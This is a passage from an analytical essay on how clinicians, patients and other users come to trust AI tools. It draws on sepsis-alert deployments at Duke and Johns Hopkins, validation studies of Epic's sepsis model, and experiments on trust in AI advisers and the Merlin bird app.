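At both hospitals, people vouched for the tool. The clinicians who promoted Sepsis Watch had worked on it for up to two years, so their endorsement was informed. The department heads at the TREWS hospital may have known less about their tool, and some staff may have followed their advice because of their authority. If an endorser leaves, their endorsement still counts as evidence, but they are no longer there to persuade new staff.

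At Duke, nurses did the support work every day by reading charts, choosing when to call and following up on treatment. The hospital had made part of this work routine, with training, written material and a tablet that one nurse handed to the next at the end of each 12-hour shift, so the service could continue when any one nurse left. One nurse thought that anybody with a good background in general medicine could do the job. But a replacement would find it harder to learn which physicians were receptive and when to call them. For TREWS, most of the support work consisted of the deployment team's adjustments to the software, which could remain after the team moved on.

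Both hospitals also gave staff somewhere to take complaints. TREWS had a feedback button, and at Duke a committee of nursing, physician and administrative leaders met monthly and approved changes. After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring nurses to phone physicians who had already ruled out sepsis or started treatment. The developers of Sepsis Watch usually handed pilot projects over to operational staff after 12 months, but they kept responsibility for this one on the principle "we built it, we own it". They used a large monitor in their office to watch for faults in the data. Committee members are easier to replace than the developers, who know how the model and its data fit together.

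### How much of the reliance came from relationships

Sendak and colleagues write that the project followed the belief that trust in a technology is "rooted in relationships". This belief guided their design, but they did not test it against alternatives. They also found that clinicians may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot and then adjusted over time. If so, the careful preparation may have helped to raise trust too high, and clinicians corrected it with experience.

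The difference between Duke's nurses and physicians is also weak evidence that relationships matter. The nurses had better access to the app, more training and regular results, and many enjoyed their new role, whereas the physicians got interruptions. Three of the eight nurses had helped to design the programme, compared with one of the seven physicians. The nurses attributed their trust to seeing the system make correct predictions. Their lack of a relationship with the physicians mattered most when they needed a physician to act, which is a separate issue from whether anyone thought the model was accurate.

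Both studies were small, and people connected with the tools carried them out. Mark Sendak, who helped to develop Sepsis Watch, co-wrote the Duke interview study. The TREWS study lists the company Bayesian Health among its affiliations. Interviewees may have been polite about a system when speaking to colleagues of the people who built it.

The TREWS results suggest that an alert can get a high response without a nurse to pass it on, though they do not show that relationships were unimportant there. In the American Medical Association's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, the physician Kathleen Blake says the researchers attributed the system's adoption to telling users which factors had triggered an alert. The clinicians whom Henry and colleagues interviewed gave this less weight. They rarely had time to explore such features and did not think knowing the logic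 behind a particular alert would change their decisions.

Wider research points to the tool as well as the people around it. Preti, Ardito and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of Machine Learning Applications in Health Care Organizations*, reviewed 34 studies. Twelve identified the engagement of staff and other stakeholders as important, and nine identified the presence of people leading the implementation. Fifteen pointed to the tool's design and 14 to its advantage over existing practice. These counts show how many studies raised each factor, not how much it mattered.

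Experience with a tool can also mislead people. Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 17 clinicians who used CONCERN, a system that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate. They trusted the system more when a prediction matched their own impression of the patient and less when it did not, although some treated the predictions as one piece of information among several. An alert is most valuable when it is right and the clinician is wrong, but at that moment it looks like a mistake to the clinician. Clinicians who never learn what happened to the patient may keep believing the alert was wrong.

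### New sites, new versions and new staff

Both systems spread beyond the staff who first used them. *Duke's Augmented Intelligence System Helps Prevent Sepsis in the ED* (Malone, 2020) reports that Duke deployed Sepsis Watch in the emergency departments of all three of its hospitals after the pilot ended in June 2019. *Intrapreneurs 2025* (Duke Institute for Health Innovation, 2025) lists an expansion of "Sepsis Watch 2.0" into Duke Regional Hospital, one of the three. Henry and colleagues report that clinicians at all five TREWS hospitals kept using it at a high rate over two years. Many users at the added sites presumably had no part in designing the systems, so staff can apparently use an alert they did not help build. None of these reports compares reliance on the alerts before and after a particular champion, nurse or developer left.

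*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the Duke model on past records of 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments in Summa Health, a community health system. Hospitals can't assume that a model will be as accurate for their patients as it was elsewhere, since even the widely used Epic Sepsis Model performs very differently from one institution to another. The test measured how well the Duke model predicts sepsis in other patients, but not whether Summa's physicians would act on the predictions, because nobody phoned them about the patients it flagged.

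By May 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared a sepsis tool from Johns Hopkins, where TREWS was developed, according to OrthoAtlanta's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026). Clearance gives a new nurse or physician a reason to trust the tool that doesn't depend on a local enthusiast, but it doesn't show whether colleagues at their own hospital still respond to the alerts or who will fix a fault in the data.

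A change of staff can also make the model less accurate, even if nobody alters the software. Sepsis Watch uses clinicians' orders as inputs, and CONCERN uses the content and frequency of nurses' notes. If new physicians order blood cultures more freely, or new nurses write fewer notes, the same inputs will mean something different than they did in the data used to build the model. A hospital with high turnover therefore has reason to recheck the accuracy of its alerts, as well as the staff's confidence in them.

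## A sepsis model adopted through the records vendor

Staff at Duke and at the TREWS hospital could question the people who had built their alerts. Most hospitals get at least some of their predictive models from the company that supplies their electronic health records, and few of their staff ever meet the developers. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, from Epic Systems, the largest US supplier of records software. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals were using it by the time outside researchers published a large test of it in 2021.

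### The 2021 test at Michigan

Researchers often use the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to summarize how well a model separates patients. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives an area of 0.5, and a perfect model has an area of 1.

Epic's information sheet reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found 0.63. They used the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019, about 7 percent of which involved sepsis. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 18 percent of all stays but identified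 only 33 percent of the sepsis cases, and 12 percent of the stays it flagged involved sepsis.

MedCity News (2021) reported that the model classified patients correctly 63 percent of the time, but the area under the curve of 0.63 is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. At the alert threshold, the model classified roughly 80 percent of stays correctly, compared with about 93 percent for a model that never raised an alert.

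The gap between the two areas came largely from how each side defined sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and timed the onset by when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Wong and colleagues used a clinical definition and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, thought Epic's definition was not the one that matters to hospitals and patients, though he did not think its analysis was wrong. A hospital could therefore have been right to believe Epic's figure and still have expected too much help in finding sepsis early.

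### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company said a higher threshold would give attending physicians and nurses fewer false alarms. It would, but it would also miss more sepsis cases, and the area under the curve would still be 0.63 because it does not depend on the threshold.

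The company added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might have missed. These seem to be the patients Wong and colleagues reported as 7 percent of sepsis cases, since about 2,500 of the stays involved sepsis. Finding them early could have been valuable, but the model flagged about 6,900 stays, or 38 for each of these patients.

Epic also told Tech Brew (2021) that the test lacked the "validation, analysis, and tuning that organizations need to do before deployment". By that standard, a hospital that trusted Epic enough to switch the model on without testing it was relying on Epic's figures more than Epic recommended.

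### Later tests of the first version

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies of the original sepsis model and got an area under the curve of 0.65 (95 percent confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). In one of those studies, the area ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

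This variation also affects how much weight Epic's own figures deserved. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, but its reported range came from only three sites. In the earlier model of endorsements, n₀ for a new hospital was therefore closer to three hospitals than to 405,000 patients.

A hospital that found Epic's accuracy figure correct for one model also could not safely assume the same for another. Patel and colleagues got an area under the curve of 0.79 for Epic's deterioration index, which predicts transfers to intensive care and deaths, almost the same as Epic's 0.80. For Epic's end-of-life model, they got 0.76, against Epic's 0.89.

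*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes another study, of about 77,000 patients, in which the sepsis model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. Like the Duke model, the first version used clinicians' treatment decisions as inputs, in its case about antibiotics, so an alert that seemed to confirm a physician's judgment could be partly repeating it. Clinicians who trust predictions that match their own impressions, as some users of CONCERN did, could easily trust such a model too much.

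### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can retrain on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports a test on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained the model. The new version did better than the old one at every site. The table shows the new version's results when each health system sets the threshold to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

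| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Area under the curve | Score that triggers an alert | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Even at the best sites, about three in four flagged patients did not have sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest area under the curve but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon or Emory, partly because a smaller share of its patients had sepsis. The thresholds differ so much that if Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases.

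These results may be slightly too favourable. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* counts patients as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, which then make the alert look correct. The researchers found that sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new model was introduced, so this effect was probably small.

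Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version without retraining it at three hospitals near Boston. When they used the peak score from each hospital stay, the area under the curve was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. When they judged each prediction separately, the area fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The second method is closer to what clinicians experience, because they have to respond to alerts as they arrive.

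A hospital can learn much of this before any clinician sees an alert. Mass General Brigham, a large Massachusetts health system, retrained the model on about 250,000 of its own encounters and then ran it silently on 198,494 more. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports areas under the curve from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis.

Small hospitals would find this much harder. Epic recommends retraining on at least 35,000 encounters. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 11,215 encounters between them in five and a half months, so either one would need nearly three years to collect enough on its own.

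In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using the better version, while more than 100 organizations were still using the original.

### Which hospitals test their models

Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, about 65 percent of which used predictive models. The University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases* reports that 61 percent of the hospitals using models had tested their accuracy on their own data, and 44 percent had tested for bias. Hospitals were more likely to test if they had built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to larger health systems, according to Healthcare Dive.

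Federal researchers have since published figures for 2024 in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). Among hospitals using predictive AI, 82 percent had tested the accuracy of at least some of their models, up from 80 percent in 2023, and 71 percent had tested all or most of them, up from 63 percent. Among independent hospitals, only 41 percent had tested all or most of their models in 2024.

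Another 15 percent of hospitals answered "don't know", and only about 3 percent said they had tested none. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the models, clinicians on the wards are unlikely to know either. Some hospitals may have lost track when the person who ran the tests left, though the survey did not ask about this.

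*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 80 percent of hospitals using the leading records vendor, which it identifies as Epic, had tested all or most of their models, compared with 52 percent of other hospitals. This counts against the idea that having a well-known vendor makes hospitals stop checking. But Epic's customers were also more likely to build some models themselves, so they may have more staff who can run a test.

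Hospitals reported all these figures themselves, and about half of those surveyed in 2024 did not respond. "Tested" could mean anything from a silent trial like the one at Mass General Brigham to a brief look at a few cases.

### Patients' trust in the hospital

Patients are one step further from the evidence, since they rely on a hospital that may in turn rely on a vendor. Nong and Platt (2025), in *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,039 US adults in mid-2023. About 66 percent had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly, and 58 percent had low trust in it to make sure an AI tool would not harm them.

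General trust in the health system was the strongest predictor of whether people trusted their system to use AI responsibly. People with high general trust had 4.29 times the odds of trusting it to do so. For example, if 20 percent of people with low general trust trusted it with AI, about 52 percent of people with high general trust would. People who had experienced discrimination while seeking care were less likely to trust it with AI. Neither health literacy nor knowledge of AI was clearly associated with trust, although the survey measured knowledge of AI with a single true-or-false question.

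People would answer this way if they transferred their trust in an institution to its use of a tool. But some people may give trusting answers to any question about hospitals. Nong and Platt surveyed people only once, so they could not see whether trust in a hospital's AI changed after trust in the hospital did.

Patients may have good reason to judge a hospital's AI by how the hospital has treated them. They cannot test a sepsis model themselves, and a hospital that is careless or unfair in other ways may well be careless with its software. But good care from doctors and nurses is weak evidence that anyone tested the model on local patients. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* reports a survey of 313 patients at an urban public health system. Participants named validation as critical to their trust, but fewer than half knew that AI was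 used to support medical decisions.

### Whether it is reasonable to rely on the vendor

Hospitals have good reasons to rely on an established vendor. Testing takes data and skilled staff, and if every hospital tested every model from scratch, much of the work would be duplicated. A vendor can also correct a fault for all its customers at once. Epic's second version addressed several of the problems researchers had found in the first, and its areas under the curve at the four health systems were in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. It is now reasonable for a hospital to give Epic's figures for this version some weight.

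The vendor can vouch for the model only in general. Its figures cannot show how accurate the model is at a particular hospital, because that depends on the hospital's patients, its threshold and how its clinicians order tests. The hospital may also have less recourse than the vendor's size suggests. *A problem of Epic proportion* (Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues, 2026) argues that high switching costs protect Epic from competitors. A hospital unhappy with one model is unlikely to replace its whole records system, although it can switch the model off or buy another.

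Everyone may assume that somebody else has checked the model. Clinicians may think the hospital tested it, while the hospital thinks the vendor did, or is reassured that hundreds of other hospitals use it. If most of those hospitals adopted it for the same reason, their number adds almost no evidence that it works. Chang and colleagues found that 74 percent of hospitals made several parties accountable for evaluating models, which could make faults more or less likely to be caught. If three parties work independently and each has a 70 percent chance of catching a fault, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or about 3 percent. If each relaxes because the others are checking, and its chance of catching the fault falls to 30 percent, the chance that all three miss it rises to 0.7³, or about 34 percent, compared with 30 percent for one careful party working alone.

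### What adoption says about motives

Trust in Epic is only one possible reason so many hospitals adopted its model. Epic did not charge for it, and it came with software the hospitals already used. Federal agencies also judge hospitals on their sepsis rates, so managers had a reason to adopt some sepsis tool. Richwine and colleagues found that in 2025 Epic's customers were 21 percentage points more likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI, after allowing for size, finances and other characteristics. Either trust or convenience could explain that difference.

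Money may also have influenced adoption. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* summarizes a 2021 investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms. Epic replied that the programme was voluntary and that hospitals could meet its sepsis requirement with another vendor's model or their own.

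It is just as hard to tell why some organizations kept the original version. They may trust Epic, lack the staff to retrain the new version, or have left the old one running unattended. Adoption figures also measure how many hospitals installed a model, not how many clinicians act on its alerts.

At the four health systems, a more accurate version of the model took over the alerts while the vendor and the workflow stayed the same. If clinicians had then begun to respond to more of the alerts, that would have suggested that their reliance followed the tool's performance. The researchers measured the accuracy of both versions but did not report how often clinicians acted on the alerts before and after the switch.

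## Experiments that vary the maker, the colleague and the accuracy

Pilots and hospital staff told interviewers that other people had influenced their trust in a tool. Their answers cannot show that the influence was real, because people often do not know why they trust something. Comparing groups such as Duke's nurses and physicians cannot show it either, because the groups differed in several ways at once. When trust in the developers and trust in the tool rise together, the first may have caused the second, the tool's performance may have raised both, or some people may be more trusting than others.

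Experiments can isolate one of these influences by assigning it at random. For example, researchers could give everyone the same tool and randomly choose whether each participant hears a colleague praise or criticize it. The two groups should be alike on average in everything else, so if one group trusts the tool clearly more, the colleague's opinion is the likely cause.

### When trust in the maker carries over

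Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping (2024), in *Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator*, ran four randomized experiments on how trust in the creator of an AI system transfers to the system. People transferred more trust when the creator could steer the system, and less when the user could steer it or it acted autonomously.

This pattern makes sense if people treat the creator's character as evidence about what the system will do. A company that can adjust its system after release can correct faults or introduce them, so its competence and honesty still matter. If users can steer the system, the results depend partly on their own choices. A highly autonomous system may do things that nobody chose, so a good opinion of its creator is a weaker guide to its behavior.

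The same reasoning applies to the Epic Sepsis Model. A hospital that retrains the second version on its own patients partly controls how the model behaves, so it should give less weight to Epic's reputation and more to the skill of its own data staff. The reasoning also suggests that departures should matter when a company keeps changing its system, because users have reason to care who makes the changes. An engineer who leaves after a fixed system like Auto-GCAS is finished doesn't affect how it works.

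A deployer's reputation can also reduce trust in a tool. Ghasemaghaei (2026), in *When Talk and Walk Diverge*, used a hiring scenario with 349 employees to test what happens when an AI system's recommendation contradicts the employer's stated policy. The contradiction made employees more likely to feel that the organization had broken an unwritten promise to them, which lowered their trust in the AI's integrity and their reliance on its recommendation. The reaction was stronger when the employer's message appealed to values. Employees can check such promises against what the tool recommends, and they may hold a broken promise against the tool as well as the employer.

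### A teammate's opinion of the AI

The F-16 test pilots said they were more willing to trust a technology when a fellow pilot presented it. Erengin, Briker and de Jong's *You, Me, and the AI* (2025) examined this kind of influence through an online experiment and an observational study that gave participants an incentive to choose well. In both, a human teammate's trust in an AI teammate strongly predicted the participant's own trust in it. This link disappeared when participants saw the human teammate as less trustworthy.

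Only the online experiment supports a causal claim, and that claim is about how trustworthy people thought the AI was. The observational study measured what people did, but the teammate and the participant may both have been responding to the AI itself. Suppose an AI performs well in half of all sessions, and each person trusts it 80 percent of the time when it does well and 20 percent when it does badly. Even if the two people never influence each other, the participant will trust the AI 68 percent of the time when the teammate trusts it and 32 percent when the teammate does not.

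The link vanished for less trustworthy teammates, which a shared response to the AI does not easily explain. The observational study therefore also provides some evidence of influence. But the cause could run the other way, since people who disagree with a teammate about the AI may come to think less of that teammate.

It is reasonable to discount the word of someone untrustworthy. It doesn't follow that a trustworthy colleague's word is worth a lot, because even an honest and capable colleague may have barely tried the tool.

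Team size may also affect how much people trust an AI teammate. Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, compared teams that had a supposed AI member with all-human teams. In 247 two-person teams, people saw the AI as less trustworthy than a human teammate and trusted it less. In 106 three-person teams, trust did not differ between the two kinds of team. Having another human on the team may have reassured people, but the second experiment also had fewer teams, which made a difference harder to detect.

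According to PsyPost's *Trust in human vs AI teammates depends on team size study finds*, the "AI" was a person trained to communicate like an AI. The lower trust in two-person teams was therefore a response to the label and the manner of speaking, and it shows little about how people respond to an AI's actual abilities.

### When an AI corrects a human adviser

Trust could also pass from the tool to the person using it. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, Schilke and Reimann report 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust in the person who disclosed it. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) instead tested the effect of having AI check an expert's work.

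The 157 participants played students planning their courses with a human adviser. In three of the six versions, the student chose an invalid course and the adviser missed it at first. Depending on the version, the adviser then found the mistake in a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check, or received an automatic warning from the AI. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule, and none could check it independently.

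The adviser's error lowered trust in the adviser. Without AI, the average rating fell from 85 to 64 on a 100-point scale. With an AI that the adviser chose to consult, it fell from 83 to 67. The AI gained no significant trust by catching the error, and it lost none through its association with an adviser who had made one. Participants also rated how likely they would be to use the adviser again, on a scale from 1 to 7:

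| AI involvement | No adviser error | Adviser error | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 |
| Adviser consults the AI | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 |
| AI checks automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 |

The smaller drops with AI suggest that a visible safeguard might reduce the loss of trust after a mistake. But each group had only 22 to 29 people, and the differences between the drops were not statistically significant.

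Kim and colleagues infer that participants held the adviser responsible even when the AI did the correcting, though they did not ask participants about responsibility directly. Part of the asymmetry may have a simpler explanation, because people who already expect good work should react much more to an error than to a correct result. In the earlier model of endorsements, if someone expects a share p of successes and that expectation has the weight of n₀ trials, one success raises the estimate by (1 − p)/(n₀ + 1), while one failure lowers it by p/(n₀ + 1). With p at 0.8 and n₀ at 10, a success adds less than 2 percentage points and a failure takes away more than 7. A study of this size would probably miss a gain in trust as small as the one the AI deserved.

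The AI in this simulation was also always right and gave no reasons, so participants had little to judge it by. The experiment does not show what would happen to trust in the adviser if the AI made the mistake.

### Assistants that are consistently right or wrong

The best evidence on how people respond to a tool's track record comes from Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They measured reliance by recording whether people adopted an adviser's answers. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

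In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers instructed it to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many adopted GPT-4.5's answer in the fifth conversation.

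| Participants | Told the correct answers? | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: 106 students | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3: 97 students | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Participants who learned the correct answers relied much less on an assistant with a bad record. Without that feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38 and 48 percent could be due to chance. Experiment 3 is the strongest test because the researchers assigned feedback at random within that experiment.

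The overall rates were lower in the third experiment because, on the last question, the assistant argued against the correct answer each participant was most confident in. In the first two experiments, the last question was one participants were unsure about. The researchers estimate that about 40 percent of participants in the first experiment would have switched answers by chance, so the always-wrong assistant did not persuade all of the 61 percent who followed it.

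Reliance changed quickly in the first experiment, where participants received feedback. When the assistant disagreed with the participant, acceptance of the always-wrong assistant fell from 56 percent in the first conversation to 35 percent in the fourth. Acceptance of the always-right assistant rose from 80 to 95 percent. In the second experiment, where nobody learned the answers, reliance did not change systematically from one conversation to the next.

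These results suggest that a colleague's endorsement is worth more when the colleague has learned how the tool's answers turned out. Someone who has used a tool every day for two years without learning this may know little more about its accuracy than a beginner. Duke's nurses received weekly results, so their good opinion of Sepsis Watch deserved more weight than it would have after the same amount of use without results.

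Some participants in the third experiment received a one-line hint naming an answer instead of a conversation. Feedback also made them discount a source that had been wrong, with 25 percent following the hint after a good record and 6 percent after a bad one. Conversation made people more likely to accept an answer, but on the main measure it did not clearly change how much the record mattered. People may have learned how far to trust a signal without needing any sense of a relationship with the assistant.

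In a fourth experiment, 263 participants took advice from either another person or GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, and all received feedback. The AI persuaded participants in 83 percent of conversations, while human advisers did so in 65 percent. On the last question, 90 percent of participants accepted the AI's answer if it had always been right before, compared with 55 percent if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 percent, too close to show that their record mattered.

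Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect software to behave more consistently than a person. Alternatively, the human advisers, who often knew little about the questions, may have given poor explanations even when they had the right answer. The experiment cannot separate these two possibilities. It also does not show how people treat a colleague they know to be human, because the researchers did not tell participants which kind of adviser they had. Of those who had a human, 53 percent thought it was an AI.

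### How trust changes after one error

A short record of an AI's performance can mislead people even when they see every mistake. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to act as military operators or social media moderators and watch an AI classify 14 images. The control groups saw no mistakes, and everyone else saw one harmless image flagged as dangerous. The researchers varied how serious the mistake was and whether it came first, last or at a random point.

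Trust averaged 3.03 out of 5 after a serious error and 3.27 after a minor one. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor error did. Among the military operators, a serious final error lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no error. Among the moderators, the drop was 0.55 points and not statistically significant, though with 16 groups the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

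It makes sense to rely less on a classifier whose errors are more serious, even if they are no more frequent. But if the classifier has not changed, one error in 14 is the same evidence whenever it occurs. A late error should count for more only if there is reason to think something has recently gone wrong, such as a faulty update. A nurse whose last alert before a colleague's departure was wrong might lose trust in the system only because of the order of events.

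*UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI* (Manne, 2025) reports that users forgave an AI's small mistakes more readily when the researchers had described it as competent. After a major mistake, trust fell sharply and the favourable description did not help. Victoria Gonzalez, one of the researchers, warns in UB School of Management's *Building trust in artificial intelligence* that trust is hard to rebuild if employees feel misled about what an AI can do. An enthusiastic colleague may therefore make people more willing to forgive a tool's small mistakes but less willing to forgive a serious one.

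### Whether experience replaces borrowed trust

Experience with a tool can evidently change how much people rely on it, at least if they find out when it is wrong. The more trials a colleague's endorsement is worth, the more slowly experience should replace it, but it is less clear how fast this happens in practice.

Jones and colleagues did not test this directly, because no colleague or known maker had recommended their assistants. Participants at first accepted much of what the assistant argued, despite a warning in the instructions that it might be wrong. Whatever the source of that initial trust, four clear corrections considerably reduced their reliance on the assistant. Trust based on a respected colleague's recommendation might last longer.

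*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, which found that system-related factors such as reliability predicted trust better than human or environmental factors did. This supports the view that the tool's performance matters a good deal. But "human factors" in such research usually means characteristics of the user, such as expertise or personality, so the comparison does not show that reliability matters more than a colleague's recommendation.

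How people are introduced to a tool can also change their experience of it. In ASU News' *Friend or foe?*, the researcher Ed Finn says that mistrust at the start of a conversation with an AI leads to deeper mistrust. A chatbot's replies depend on what the user writes, so a wary user may get worse answers and take them as confirmation that the chatbot can't be trusted. Two people who heard different things about the same chatbot could therefore get different evidence about it.

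Researchers could test whether people's own experience with a tool replaces the trust they took from a colleague's recommendation. They could have a colleague recommend an accurate tool to some people and an inaccurate one to others, give everyone feedback, and partway through replace the colleague for a random half of each group. If those people then relied on the tool less than people who kept the colleague and saw the same record, some of their reliance must still have depended on the original colleague. None of these experiments replaces the colleague partway through.

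### Whether ratings match behaviour

Questionnaires and behaviour agree only partly. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who received no feedback rated the always-right assistant as wrong less often than the always-wrong one, but they followed the two almost equally, 90 and 89 percent of the time. They may have vaguely sensed that one assistant was worse without being sure enough to act on it. With only a survey, researchers could have concluded that participants were adjusting to the assistant's accuracy, when their decisions showed no sign of it.

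*Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking, found a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated trust in an AI and how often they followed its advice, so trust accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in reliance. People who trusted the AI less also used the underlying evidence more, and one said they had to check the AI's claims because they did not trust it.

In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), trust in an AI's competence was the only dimension of trust that predicted reliance after the researchers controlled for participants' prior views, though the statistical evidence was thin (p = 0.04). If the result holds more widely, liking a tool's maker may raise trust ratings without changing what people do, unless it also makes them think the tool is more capable.

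People can rely more on a source they trust less. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they trusted human experts more than AI but turned to AI more often, partly because they feared looking incompetent in front of a person. AI is also easier to reach. When a knowledgeable colleague leaves, staff might use an AI tool more because they have nobody else to ask, even if their trust in it falls.

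### Short experiments and long working relationships

Most of these findings come from brief encounters between strangers. The advising study took about 17 minutes. Participants can judge whether a stranger seems competent and honest, but they have little chance to learn whether that person cares about them. Mayer and colleagues thought people learn this through direct dealings over time. The experiments may therefore underestimate how much of people's trust in an AI system comes from their trust in a colleague they have worked with for years.

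Long acquaintance could also make people better at judging a colleague's opinion. A nurse who knows that a colleague praises every new gadget can discount the praise, while a stranger in an experiment lacks that history. A teammate's opinion could therefore have a larger or smaller effect in a laboratory than on a hospital ward.

Longer studies can lose many of their participants. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* describes a US survey that asked people about their favourite AI system six times between late 2024 and mid-2025. It began with 1,007 people and had 434 left by the sixth round. If people who grew disappointed with AI were more likely to stop answering, the remaining answers would make trust look more durable than it was.

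## A bird app, Chinese language models and the maker's name

In the laboratory experiments, the makers and colleagues were mostly strangers or fictional. People who install an app or open a chatbot often know who made it but may know little else about it.

### What Merlin's users took from the Cornell Lab

Merlin is a free phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. Its developer, the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, is a research institution with a long record in bird science and conservation. For *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), Kim, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 regular users, from novices to experts in both birds and AI, and sorted their answers by Mayer and colleagues' three grounds for trust: ability, integrity and benevolence.

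Most users judged the app's accuracy from their own experience, and said it was right nine or ten times out of ten. Only one relied on its popularity, reasoning that an app with so many users must be fairly accurate. The users' estimate was probably about right, since in 2016 one of the developers put the accuracy of photo identification at around 90 percent for good photos.

The users had no such experience to help them judge the app's integrity. None of them knew how it worked, because Cornell had not made that public. Fourteen of the 20 knew who had developed it, and users inferred its integrity from the lab's reputation. "Just go straight to Cornell," one advised anybody who wanted to learn about a bird. Users inferred the app's benevolence from the birding community's good reputation. One contrasted Merlin with "creepy" voice assistants, and two hoped the data it collected about them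 would go to science or conservation.

People can learn how capable a tool is by using it, but they learn much less about its maker's integrity. A birder who sees the bird can tell whether Merlin named it correctly, but can't tell from a thousand correct names what the lab does with their location. Suppose the lab sold Merlin to an advertising company that didn't change the software. Users could reasonably expect the same accuracy, and they could keep checking it. But they would have lost their reason for trusting the app with their location, and if that trust was now misplaced, they might not notice for years.

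Three users who knew little about birds said they could not judge the app's ability either. One said, "As far as I know, it's been perfect," but added that they would not recognize a mistake. These users resemble the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments who never learned the correct answers. Without evidence of the app's accuracy, these three may have to rely on the lab's name for that as well. Kim and colleagues also think the reputations of the lab and the birding community raised users' opinion of all three qualities, including ability.

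### Trusting the app and doubting the bird

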